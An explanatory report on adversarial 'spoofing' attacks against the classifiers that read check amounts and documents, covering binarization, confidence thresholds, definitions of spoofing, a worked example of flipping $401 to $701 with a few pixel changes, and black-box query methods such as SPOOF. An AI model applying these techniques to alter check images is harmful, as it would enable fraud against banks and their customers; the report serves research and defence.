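# Spoofing attacks on the image classifiers that read checks and documents

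## How machines read checks and documents

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use them to read the amounts on checks, and other firms and public bodies use them to read license plates, passports, receipts, invoices and insurance documents. In a spoofing attack, someone gives the classifier an image that it misclassifies with enough confidence for the surrounding system to accept the result. For example, a bank's software could record $701 for a check that the customer wrote for $401.

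Text readers usually convert a photograph to pure black and white before reading it. Engineers call the result a binary image because every pixel has one of two values. In this report, a *binary image classifier* is a classifier of black-and-white images, and it may have thousands of possible answers. In machine learning, though, a "binary classifier" is usually one with only two answers. Document processing also uses these, and this report calls them *two-class classifiers*. *Detection and Mitigation of Cyber Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2021), a patent application for a defense against spoofing, describes one that takes the image of a check and classifies it as spoofed or not spoofed.

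### Why banks exchange images

Until the early 2000s, US banks often had to carry the original paper check from the bank where a customer deposited it to the bank that would pay it. The Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, known as Check 21, took effect on October 28, 2004 and removed much of the legal obstacle to keeping the paper at the first bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions about Check 21*, the law created the "substitute check", a paper copy of the front and back of the original with the same legal standing. A bank can now send only an image of the check, and a substitute can be printed from it if the receiving bank or its customer wants paper. Banks exchange images by agreement, because the law does not require any bank to accept them. The original is often destroyed, leaving the image as the best record of what the customer wrote.

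The Federal Reserve Banks, the regional arms of the US central bank, went from 48 check-processing centers in 1979 to one in 2010, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). They still accept paper checks, but the vast majority of their check services now handle electronic data and images.

Banks exchange check images in binary form, with each pixel either black or white. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 3* (2021) requires image files to conform to X9.100-187, a standard from the Accredited Standards Committee X9 (ASC X9), which writes technical standards for the US financial industry. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Check 21-Enabled Products Technical Information* names the 2013 edition. X9.100-187 specifies how a file holds a batch of checks, with their data and images, but not how the images are compressed. A companion ASC X9 standard, *TIFF Image Format for Image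 Exchange* (2014), covers black-and-white images stored as TIFF 6.0 files with Group 4 compression and leaves grayscale to a separate standard. One catalogue lists the 2014 edition as active, but the American National Standards Institute's web store marks it "Historical", so a newer edition may have replaced it. According to an older guide from BankersOnline, a site for bank compliance staff, the Federal Reserve also required black-and-white TIFF images, at 200 to 240 dots per inch, and refused grayscale.

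Check use has been declining for a quarter of a century, but payers in the United States still wrote 9.7 billion checks in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*, released in July 2026. Payees or their banks converted about half a billion of those into electronic transfers. The other 9.2 billion cleared as checks, down from 42.6 billion in 2000, and moved $24.45 trillion. The average check grew from $945 to $2,653 over the same period, so checks now make up 4 percent of noncash payments by number but 17 percent by value.

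Most of that value comes from businesses. Consumers made only 2.5 percent of their payments by check in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Innovations in payments acceptance play out in consumer check use* (2025), but 59 percent of the firms in a survey covered by PYMNTS's *Fed Raises Check Fees as Businesses Keep Writing Them* (2026) used checks. In December 2025 the Federal Reserve asked the public what it should do with its own aging check system, with options that ranged from heavy new investment to a substantial winding down. In November 2026 it announced changes to "streamline and adjust" the service (Federal Reserve, 2026), along with new prices from January that are 5.4 percent higher on average, according to PYMNTS.

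### One check for $401

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) is the best public account of how check software behaves under attack. The group licensed software from companies that supply check processing to major US banks. One of the example checks it printed was for $401. Suppose a customer deposits that check by phone.

The phone takes a color photograph. Software can reduce it to gray, so that each pixel holds one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It then binarizes the picture: it compares every pixel with a cut-off value and keeps only the result of the comparison. Balkanski and colleagues used a cut-off of 128 when they prepared their sets of handwritten digits and letters. Written as a formula, a gray value *v* becomes ⌊*v*/128⌋, that is, *v* divided by 128 and rounded down. Values from 0 to 127 become 0, or black, and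 values from 128 to 255 become 1, or white. Here is an invented row of seven pixels that crosses the downstroke of the 4:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray value | 231 | 140 | 127 | 38 | 52 | 129 | 214 |
| Binary value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The stroke comes out three pixels wide. The third pixel (127) and the sixth (129) were almost the same shade of gray, but they fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. The sixth and seventh (129 and 214) were plainly different shades, but they came out the same. Binarization removes nearly all small variations in shade, except close to the cut-off, where a tiny variation can switch a pixel between black and white, the largest change possible.

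Commercial systems do not have to use a cut-off of 128, and the choice can determine whether the writing is legible. *Image Quality Analysis (banking)*, from the scanner maker Digital Check, shows the same check captured with two settings. One setting turns the printed background black and obscures the writing, while the other removes the background and leaves the writing clear. Banks also try to prevent the problem through check design. A 2025 guide for business customers from the bank UMB asks for designs whose background "washes out" in a black-and-white scan. The Reserve Banks run automatic quality tests on each check they process, with a failure point for each measure. BankersOnline's list of such tests includes document length and height, torn corners and skew. These tests check whether an image is usable, and a system can still misread the amount on an image that passes them all.

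Next the software has to find the amount, which a US check states twice. The *courtesy amount* is in digits, usually in a box at the right ("401.00"), and the *legal amount* is in words ("four hundred one"). The software cuts out the two regions and treats each as a separate small image. A separate line of characters along the bottom edge gives the paying bank's routing number, the account number and the check's serial number. Printers put that line in magnetic ink so that sorting machines can read it reliably. Customers can write the amount in ordinary ink, so a machine has to read it from the picture.

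Each region then goes to its own classifier. One reads the amount in digits, a task called courtesy amount recognition, and the other reads the amount in words, called legal amount recognition. Each classifier returns a short list of likely amounts with a confidence for each.

### What a reader computes

The definitions in Balkanski and colleagues' paper are short enough to give in full. Let *d* be the number of pixels in a binary image. The image is then a list **x** of *d* zeros and ones. Let *m* be the number of classes. For a digit reader the classes are the ten digits; for an amount reader they are amounts; for a general text reader they are strings of characters. A classifier is a function

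*F* : {0,1}^*d* → [0,1]^*m*

that turns the image into *m* numbers between 0 and 1, which together sum to 1. The number *F*(**x**)ᵢ is the confidence that the image belongs to class *i*. The predicted class *y* is the one with the highest confidence:

*y* = argmaxᵢ *F*(**x**)ᵢ

The model's last step, called softmax, makes its output numbers sum to 1. That doesn't guarantee calibration, which means that readings with a confidence of 0.94 are right 94 times in 100.

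The classifier predicts a class for every image, even a smudge, so a bank also needs a rule for when to act on the prediction. The *acceptance threshold* *t* is the lowest confidence at which the system acts on a reading without referring it to a person, so the system accepts a single reading when *F*(**x**)_*y* ≥ *t*. Raising the threshold lets fewer misreadings through but sends more genuine checks to human readers, which costs the bank money.

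With two amount readers, which can be written *F*_C for the courtesy amount and *F*_L for the legal amount, the system also compares the predictions. The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 0.80 for both readers:

| Digits | Words | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $401 at 0.94 | $401 at 0.88 | Accept $401 |
| $401 at 0.94 | $401 at 0.62 | Refer: low confidence in the words |
| $701 at 0.91 | $401 at 0.88 | Refer: the amounts differ |

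In the last row, both readers are confident but one is wrong, and comparing their amounts reveals the error. An attacker has to make both readers report the same wrong amount, which is considerably harder than fooling one. Real systems differ in the details. According to the patent application, most conventional systems merge the two readings into one amount and one combined confidence, and usually end their checks there. The software that Balkanski and colleagues licensed reported confidences for only a few of the most probable amounts, so the confidences a user sees may not add up to 1.

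For the $401 check, the two readings agree and the bank books the deposit. From this point, the amount is sent as a number as well as an image. Under Operating Circular No. 3, the sending bank should encode the dollar amount next to the routing number before a Reserve Bank receives the check, unless it has paid for a service that does the encoding. The paying bank almost always receives the check overnight and takes the money from the writer's account on the next business day. About 2.2 billion of the checks that cleared in 2024 didn't need to go to another bank because they were "on-us", meaning that the same bank held both accounts.

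Such readers work very well on single characters when nobody is attacking them. Balkanski and colleagues trained five models on binarized versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, so *d* is 784. The simplest model, a logistic regression, identified 91.9 percent of the digits correctly. A convolutional network, a type of neural network built for images, reached 99.0 percent. Lowercase letters were harder, and accuracy on them ranged from 80.9 to 95.0 percent.

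Whole amounts are harder to read than single digits, partly because each digit adds a chance of error. If a reader gets each digit right 99 times in 100 and its errors are independent, it will get all of a five-digit amount right only about 95 times in 100. Digits also run together in real handwriting. The group trained another model on 5,793 images of amounts in digits, between two and eight digits long, from the checks of a Uruguayan bank. It combined a convolutional layer with an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order and carries information from one part to the next. Its precision was 85.7 percent, which would have won a 2014 competition on the same images. An error in roughly one amount out of seven is far too many for a bank to book without review, which helps explain why check software uses a second reading and a threshold. Printed text is easier. Tesseract, a widely used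 open-source text reader, had an accuracy of 96.5 percent on printed words in the group's tests.

These systems are all built specifically for reading. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer, can also read documents. They generate text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so the definition of *F* fits them only loosely. Balkanski and colleagues tested check software in 2020, before vision-language models came into general use, and their results apply to the older, specialized systems.

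### Adversarial examples

The errors described so far are accidents of handwriting and scanning. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that someone can also cause errors on purpose, by changing an image so slightly that a person hardly notices. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*. In the notation above, the attacker starts with an image **x** that the classifier reads correctly as *y* and looks for a similar image **x′** that the classifier misreads. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of a license plate, 23FC6A, and a nearly identical picture that the software reads as a different plate.

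"Similar" needs a measure. For binary images a natural one is the *pixel distance*, the number of pixels in which the two images differ. The literature writes it as the L0 distance:

‖**x** − **x′**‖₀ = the number of positions *i* at which *x*ᵢ ≠ *x′*ᵢ

If the second pixel in the row from the 4 turned from white to black, the row would change from 1100011 to 1000011, and the distance would be 1. An attacker usually sets a limit *k* and considers only images within that distance of the original. Even a small limit allows many images. An MNIST digit has 784 neighbors at distance 1 and 306,936 at distance 2, and the number keeps rising steeply from there. The measure is crude in that it counts changed pixels but ignores how visible the changes are.

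How an attacker searches among these images depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's structure and all the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to calculate how changes in the input affect the output. Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov assumed this access in an earlier attack on text readers, which worked on grayscale images. A fraudster is unlikely to have such access to a bank's check software. It is more realistic to assume *black-box* access, in which the attacker can only submit images and see the results.

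A *query* is one submission of an image to the classifier to see its output. Balkanski and colleagues assumed fairly generous black-box access, in which every query returns the confidences as well as the predicted class. The licensed check software returned both. A system that returned only the final amount would give the attacker less information, because most single-pixel changes shift the confidences slightly without changing the prediction.

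Each query takes time, and paid services also charge for it. Testing a change to every pixel of an MNIST digit, one at a time, takes 784 queries. The images of handwritten amounts from the Uruguayan bank have around 50,000 pixels each, so with the same method an attacker would need about 50,000 queries to choose a single pixel.

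## What it means to spoof a classifier

"Spoofing" had several meanings in computer security before anyone applied the word to check images, and the patent application for a defense against such attacks combines two of them. Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, filed the application in February 2021, and the US version became a patent in January 2024, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2024*. In the background section, Balkanski and colleagues first describe a spoofing attack as one in which a malicious party "impersonates another device or user on a network", for example to steal data or bypass access controls. In the next sentence, they describe spoofing attacks as image distortions, invisible to people, that cause a model to misclassify the image.

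Spoofing a classifier is different from impersonating someone on a network. A network impersonator lies about who is sending the data, but the data may be ordinary and the receiving computer may read it correctly. A distorted check image can come from the customer's own phone and account, in which case the bank identifies the sender correctly but misreads the amount. In their 2020 paper on the same algorithms, Balkanski and colleagues write of "adversarial attacks" and don't use the word "spoofing."

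The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from official documents. Its entry for *spoofing* includes a narrow definition, faking the sending address of a transmission to gain illegal entry to a system, and a broad one, "the deliberate inducement of a user or resource to take incorrect action". The broad definition covers an altered check, but it also covers a phone call that talks a bank clerk into making a transfer, so it is too broad to single out attacks on classifiers.

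### A false trait at the sensor

The word has yet another meaning in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other traits. Chingovska (2015), in *Trustworthy Biometric Verification under Spoofing Attacks*, defines a spoofing attack as claiming another user's identity by forging a copy of that user's trait and presenting it to the system. A simple example is holding a printed photograph of someone's face up to a camera. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, use the word the same way and treat spoofing as one of several kinds of attack on classifiers, along with misspelling words in spam to get it past a filter.

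Chingovska distinguishes spoofing from some related techniques. A "zero-effort impostor" presents their own face and relies on a chance resemblance. An indirect attack tampers with the system behind the sensor, for instance by altering its stored user records. Disguise hides a person's identity but doesn't necessarily pass them off as someone else.

The photograph and the altered check fool their systems in nearly opposite ways. The system correctly recognizes the customer's face in the photograph, as a person would, and its only error is concluding that the customer is there. In the attack on the $401 check, the check is real and the customer may be too, but the software misreads an amount that a person looking at the same image would read correctly.

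The international standards bodies ISO and IEC prefer the term "presentation attack". Their *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines it as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system", so a failed attempt still counts. The standard covers only attacks at the capture device. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms uses "injection attack" for feeding false media directly into a program, and one of its examples is a falsified image of identity evidence. The check attack belongs with injection attacks, at least in the form that Balkanski and colleagues thought most practical, in which the attacker substitutes an image file for the phone camera's picture.

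### Three conditions

A useful definition should cover both the photograph and the altered check, but not every fraud that happens to involve an image. The following one has three conditions. Someone spoofs a classifier when all of them hold:

- **Misrepresentation:** the person knowingly presents an image as something it is not.
- **False output:** the classifier gives a wrong answer to the question its designers built it to answer.
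- **Acceptance:** the system acts on that answer without referring it to a person.

A *spoofed image* is one that somebody made for this purpose. The altered $401 check meets the first condition because the attacker presents it as a faithful picture of what the customer wrote. The photograph meets the second because a face login is meant to detect whether the customer is present, and it wrongly indicates that they are.

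Two of the conditions can be written in classifier notation. If *y*\* is the right answer, the output is false when *y* ≠ *y*\*. Acceptance is the threshold rule given earlier. For a check, both amount readers have to meet it with the same wrong *y*. Misrepresentation cannot be written this way because it depends on what a person claims and knows. Two people can submit identical images, one honestly and one not. In a note to its definitions, ISO/IEC similarly states that automatic detection of presentation attacks "cannot infer" the subject's intent.

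The misrepresentation condition is necessary because without it, every ordinary error would be a spoof. The model trained on amounts from the Uruguayan bank got about one in seven wrong with nobody attacking it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) similarly adopt a definition of adversarial examples that requires an attacker to have designed the input to cause a mistake. They argue that what matters is who supplied the input, and that the image need not be special or close to some original.

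The definition requires a false output because it would otherwise include frauds that have nothing to do with the classifier. If a thief deposits a stolen check for $401 and the software reads $401, more accurate software would not have prevented the fraud. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker can reach a goal more easily without causing a labeling error, research on such errors may be missing something important about that system's security.

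Acceptance is the most debatable of the three. Without it, a misreading sent to a human reviewer would count the same as one that moved money. But a bank's security staff would also want to record failed attempts, so the ISO/IEC approach of defining an attack by its goal suits them better. Including acceptance also makes spoofing depend on the system's settings. In the patent application, Balkanski and colleagues give a confidence of 0.909 for the $401 check that the software read as $701. A bank with a threshold of 0.80 would accept that reading, while one with a threshold of 0.95 would send it to a reviewer, so the image would count as a spoof only at the first bank.

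That tradeoff seems worthwhile because it keeps two kinds of harm apart. Biggio and colleagues call it an "integrity violation" when a classifier passes malicious samples as legitimate, and an "availability violation" when an attack denies legitimate users access. Someone who made a bank refer thousands of good checks could do real damage without getting anything false accepted.

### What a person sees and what the machine reports

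False images differ in whom they deceive. The table sorts them into four cases, using the $401 check where possible.

| Case | A person sees | The machine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading attack | A check for $401 | $701 |
| Forged alteration | A check for $701, which the customer wrote for $401 | $701 |
| Genuine-looking image from a false source | An ordinary check or signature | Genuine |
| Meaningless image | Noise, or an almost blank picture | Some class, with high confidence |

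In a *misreading attack*, a person still reads the true content, but the machine reads something else. Most research on adversarial examples concerns this case, though researchers disagree about how well the attacker must hide the change. Gilmer and colleagues describe five possible rules. Under the strictest, the attacker may change a given image only in ways that no person could detect. A looser rule allows visible changes that preserve the content. A third allows any input that looks real, and a fourth allows any input with the required content, such as any picture of a cat. The loosest allows any input. According to the survey *SoK* (2024), researchers historically studied the two strictest settings and have only recently extended the work to inputs that merely look real or carry the required content.

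For checks, the strictest rule requires more than an attacker needs. Nobody at the bank has the original image for comparison, so the altered one only has to look normal by itself. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks on human viewers, lists properties that suit this situation better: a person would give both images the same label, the model reads the original correctly but fails on the altered one, and a person who sees only the altered image does not think it was modified. These properties include no fixed limit on the size of the change. A limit on pixel distance is therefore best understood as a convenient stand-in for "looks normal".

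A *forged alteration* changes the content of the check itself, so the person and the machine both correctly read the altered amount, $701. Comparing the image with the booked amount reveals a misreading attack, but not a forged alteration, because the two amounts match. Evidence of the alteration has to come from elsewhere, such as the customer's own records or traces of the old ink.

A *genuine-looking image from a false source* may have no original. Someone could draw a signature by hand or generate an entire check on a computer. The image's content is what it appears to be, and only its origin is false. NIST defines authenticity as the property that data "originated from its purported source". In the patent application, Balkanski and colleagues count this case as deceiving a model, which for them includes getting it to recognize synthetic or manipulated data as authentic.

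No classifier can always detect a forged document from the image alone. The output *F*(**x**) depends only on the pixels, so if a forged document and a genuine one produce the same **x**, the classifier must classify both the same way. Such a match is very unlikely with detailed color photographs, but binarization makes it more likely by discarding the shade of the ink and the texture of the paper, which might have revealed the forgery.

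A *meaningless image* does not deceive people. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF* (an acronym), produced nearly blank pictures that modern photograph classifiers assigned to a class with near-certainty. Earlier researchers named such pictures "fooling images", and *SPOOF* distinguishes them from adversarial examples, which start from a natural picture. A digit reader has no "not a digit" class, so it cannot classify a meaningless image correctly. It seems reasonable to call any confident answer false, since the system will treat it as a reading of a digit that isn't there. Getting a meaningless image accepted as a check would be harder, because the software must first find the regions that hold the amounts.

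The table leaves out the case in which a person sees that the content has changed but the machine's output stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a study of such images with 40 human evaluators. Models that were more robust to ordinary adversarial examples tended to agree with people less often on these images. A check reader with this fault might still report $401 after someone had visibly changed the amount to $701. That output would be false for the altered check, even though it is the amount the customer wrote, and a forger who wanted the larger amount would gain nothing from it.

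### Hard cases

Five situations test the definition. In the first four, assume that the system accepts the result.

| Situation | Misrepresentation | False output | Acceptance | Spoof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest 1 that looks like a 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chemically washed check | Yes | Not from the amount readers; yes from an authenticity classifier | Yes | Only of the authenticity classifier |
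| A true image deposited twice | Yes, if the claim to be new counts | No | Yes | No |
| A skilled signature forgery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An altered image referred to a person | Yes | Yes | No | Attempt only |

If someone honestly writes a 1 and the software reads a 7, that is an ordinary error, because the writer has not misrepresented anything. On a check, the amount in words would usually expose the mistake, but an invoice may state a number only once. The table takes the writer's meaning as the truth, but if nine people in ten would also read a 7, one could argue that the output is correct and the handwriting is at fault. A harder case is a supplier who searches a pile of honest invoices for a badly written 1 and submits that invoice because the software will misread it. The supplier has altered nothing, but is knowingly passing off a 1 as a 7. It is sensible to count this as misrepresentation,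 though it stretches the idea of an attacker who "designed" the input.

To wash a check, a thief removes ink with chemicals and writes in a new amount. Amount readers correctly report the new figure because they are designed to read what is on the check, and they cannot determine how much the customer agreed to pay. An authenticity classifier is a two-class classifier that judges whether something is genuine. If it passes the washed check as genuine, the thief has spoofed it. A bank that uses only amount readers can therefore lose money to a washed check without anyone having spoofed a classifier.

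Depositing the same unaltered check image twice is not a spoof, because the classifiers that read the amount get it right both times. The second deposit falsely implies that nobody has deposited the check before, but whether that makes the image "something it is not" depends on the definition. The second deposit resembles what NIST calls a replay attack, in which an attacker resends captured messages to pass for one of the parties, except that a customer who deposits a check twice need not pretend to be anyone else. A better classifier of single images could not catch it, since identical images get identical outputs. The bank has to keep a record of earlier deposits and compare the new one with them.

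In a skilled forgery, someone imitates a customer's signature well enough that an authenticity classifier accepts it. This meets all three conditions for a spoof and is close to the biometric sense of the term. It isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because there is no original image from which to count changed pixels and the forgery may also convince a person. If a thief instead signs in his own handwriting and a lax classifier accepts it, the three conditions still hold, but Chingovska would call him a zero-effort impostor and count him separately. Her distinction is useful for measurement because a classifier that is good at rejecting strangers' signatures may still be bad at rejecting careful imitations.

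If an altered image makes the software misread the amount, but its confidence is too low or the two software readers disagree, the bank refers the check to a human reviewer. This is an attempted spoof. Published success rates can include such attempts. Balkanski and colleagues count an attack as successful when both software readers give the same wrong amount, and call the result "high confidence" when each reader's confidence is at least 50 percent. If both gave the same wrong amount with a confidence of 0.55, the check would meet both standards, but a bank with a threshold of 0.80 would refer it. In a misreading attack, the reviewer still reads the correct amount, $401, and corrects the software's error. With a forged alteration, the reviewer may well read $701 and approve it, in which case the forger has deceived the reviewer and not the software.

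## Confidence scores and how an attacker can move them

A bank's acceptance rule depends on the confidence, which a neural network computes in two steps. It first gives each class a *raw score*, which researchers call a logit. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means stronger evidence for the class. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into confidences. If the raw scores are *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, the confidence in class *i* is

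*F*(**x**)ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₘ))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An amount reader can output only three amounts, and for the $401 check it produces raw scores of 6 for $401, 3 for $701 and 1 for $901. An attacker has found pixels where each change lowers the $401 score by 0.5 and raises the $701 score by 0.5. The confidences below are rounded, so some rows don't add up to exactly 1.

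| Pixels changed | Raw scores | $401 | $701 | $901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5.5, 3.5, 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 1 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 3.5, 5.5, 1 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

After four pixel changes the reader predicts $701, but its confidence of 0.72 is below the threshold of 0.80, so the bank refers the check. A fifth change raises the confidence to 0.87 and the bank accepts $701, so the threshold made the attacker change one more pixel.

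A stricter threshold makes the attack only slightly harder. The attacker would need seven changes to pass 0.95 and eight to pass 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 would also make the bank refer the genuine check, because its confidence before rounding is 0.947.

The raw-score lead an attacker needs grows slowly as the threshold rises, because softmax depends on the gaps between raw scores. If only two classes matter, the leading one reaches a confidence of *t* when its raw score is ahead by ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)). The required lead is 1.4 for a threshold of 0.80, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999, so each further 9 adds about 2.3 points. In a real image, some pixels affect the score more than others. An attacker who changes the most effective ones first will gain less from later changes, and a high threshold may then require so many that the check no longer looks normal. A threshold therefore makes an attack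 harder, by an amount that depends on the classifier, but doesn't rule it out.

### What a confidence of 0.95 means

A confidence of 0.95 looks like a 95 percent chance of being right, but it is one only if the classifier is calibrated. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the standard definition. Let *Ŷ* be the predicted class, *Y* the true class and *P̂* the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated when

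P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

To measure how poorly a classifier is calibrated, researchers usually sort its predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. They then average these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The result is the *expected calibration error*, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

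High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer errors. The simplest remedy in the paper, and often the best, was *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by the same number before softmax. Engineers choose that number using labeled images. If they chose 2 for the example reader, the raw scores for the honest check would become 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence in $401 would fall from 0.95 to 0.77. The classes stay in the same order, so the predicted amount doesn't change. For an attacker, temperature scaling is much like a change of threshold, since the same pixel changes still push the raw scores in the same directions.

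Even a perfectly calibrated confidence is relative to the classes on the list. Adding the same number to every raw score doesn't change the softmax output, so raw scores of −4, −7 and −9 also give confidences of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. A smudge that offers little evidence for any amount can get the same confidence as clear handwriting.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, explain this in terms of probability. An ordinary classifier estimates only *p*(*y*|**x**), the probability of each class given the image. By Bayes' rule,

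*p*(*y*|**x**) = *p*(**x**|*y*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(**x**)

Here *p*(**x**) is the probability of seeing such an image at all, and dividing by it removes that information from the answer. A confidence of 0.95 in $401 means $401 scored much higher than the other amounts. It doesn't measure whether the image shows an amount, or whether the customer wrote it. An authenticity classifier has the same limitation because it only compares "genuine" with "fake", and it will label an image as one or the other even when the image contains no document.

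### Lowering the true class or raising another

An attacker can lower the confidence in the true class, raise the confidence in a chosen class, get high confidence for a meaningless image, or change the confidence without changing the predicted class. The worked example combined the first two, but they have different effects when used separately.

An attacker might only be able to weaken the evidence for $401, perhaps by breaking up the strokes of the 4. If each change lowers the raw score for $401 by 0.5 without affecting the other scores, the prediction switches to $701 after seven changes, with a confidence of only 0.57. Eleven changes raise that confidence above a threshold of 0.80, but no number of changes can raise it above 0.90, because the confidence in $901 rises toward 0.12 as the confidence in $401 falls. Lowering the score of the true amount is enough for an attacker who wants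 any error, or who wants the bank to refer the check. A fraudster usually wants a particular larger amount, which means raising the confidence in that amount. Researchers call this a *targeted* attack, and it is generally harder.

With softmax, a classifier is unsure only when its top raw scores are nearly equal. In the worked example, confidence drops below 0.80 only when the highest score leads the next by less than about 1.4. Few images fall in that range, so the classifier is confident about almost all of them, including those just beyond the point where its prediction changes. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) describes targeted attacks on a design that was supposed to keep confidence low on attacked images.

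Output codes replace the single raw score for each class with a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s. The network is trained to reproduce the codeword of the correct class, and its confidence in each class depends on how closely its output matches that class's codeword. An attacker has to change several outputs together, and the confidence rises more gradually, so an image that barely crosses into the wrong class should get a low confidence score. The designers, Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami, reported in 2019 that output codes cut the success rate of a well-known attack from 100 percent to 29 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

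Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access and wrote a new attack that works on the code outputs one at a time. One setting controls how firmly each output must match the target codeword before the attack stops. They attacked 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, each with a random target class.

| | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 88.0% | 82.7% |
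| Average confidence in the target class | 0.546 | 0.993 |
| Average confidence in the true class of the unaltered images | 0.908 | 0.908 |

At the weakest setting, a confidence threshold would have caught the typical attacked image. At the strongest, the attacked images had higher average confidence than the clean ones, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that no confidence threshold could separate them. Judging by the reported image quality, the changes to the images were only about 40 percent larger at the strongest setting. The success rate fell slightly, partly because the count at this setting left out images that didn't reach the required margin.

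The result suggests that it is not enough to test defenses only against attacks that stop as soon as the prediction changes. It is less informative about checks, since a fraudster is unlikely to have white-box access to the classifier. Handwritten digits were also harder to attack than photographs. On MNIST, the most intensive version of the new attack succeeded 72.3 percent of the time and distorted the images far more.

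### High confidence in a meaningless image

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reports the classic experiment on meaningless images. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of images and kept those the classifier scored with the highest confidence for each class. The digit reader they tested misread fewer than 1 percent of ordinary MNIST digits. In under 50 generations, every run produced images for all ten digits that a person couldn't recognize but that the reader classified with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

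To defend against such images, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit reader with an extra class for them. An evolutionary algorithm still produced new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked a photograph classifier, which seemed harder to fool. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they evolved each pixel separately, the median confidence was only 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations. A method that produced symmetric and repeating patterns reached 88.11 percent.

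In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated both experiments and found that much of the apparent resistance came from a limited search. On the same type of network, evolving each pixel separately gave a median confidence of 25.89 percent with the original budget of 8,000 queries per class and 99.91 percent with 50,000.

Their own method, SPOOF, is much simpler. It starts with an all-black image, picks a random pixel and color channel, and tries a random brightness there. If the confidence in the target class rises, the change stays; otherwise the method discards it. It repeats this up to 50,000 times, using one query each time and no knowledge of the network's internals. Gupta and colleagues ran it on three ImageNet classifiers for all 1,000 classes:

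| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% |

For the two older designs, the gap between the median and the mean shows that the method did poorly on a minority of classes. It worked for nearly every class on ViT-B/16, the newest design.

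Gupta and colleagues then retrained each classifier with an extra class made up of 10,000 fooling images. With 150,000 queries instead of 50,000, SPOOF reached a median confidence of at least 97 percent on all three. This wasn't the strongest possible test of retraining, because they adjusted only the last layer of each network.

The digit result is the closest to check reading. SPOOF reached 99.68 percent confidence on an MNIST digit classifier, but it had to change 21 percent of the pixels, or about 165 of 784, a much larger share than for photographs. It could also use any shade of gray, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how easily a classifier that reads only black-and-white images would be fooled.

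### The same reading with a different confidence

The last manipulation changes the confidence score but not the predicted class. In the worked example, changing two pixels lowers the confidence in $401 from 0.95 to 0.72, so the bank refers a check that its software has read correctly. An attacker can also raise the confidence to prevent a referral. If the software misreads a genuine 1 as a 7 with a confidence of 0.60, the bank would normally refer the check, but it won't if an attacker raises the confidence to 0.85.

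*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) is an early systematic study of attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its predicted class. The attacker calculates which small change to the image would most affect the confidence, lowering it when the prediction is right and raising it when the prediction is wrong. If the change alters the predicted class, the attacker halves the size of the change and tries again. In the black-box version, the attacker does the calculation on substitute models and queries the real one only for its predicted class.

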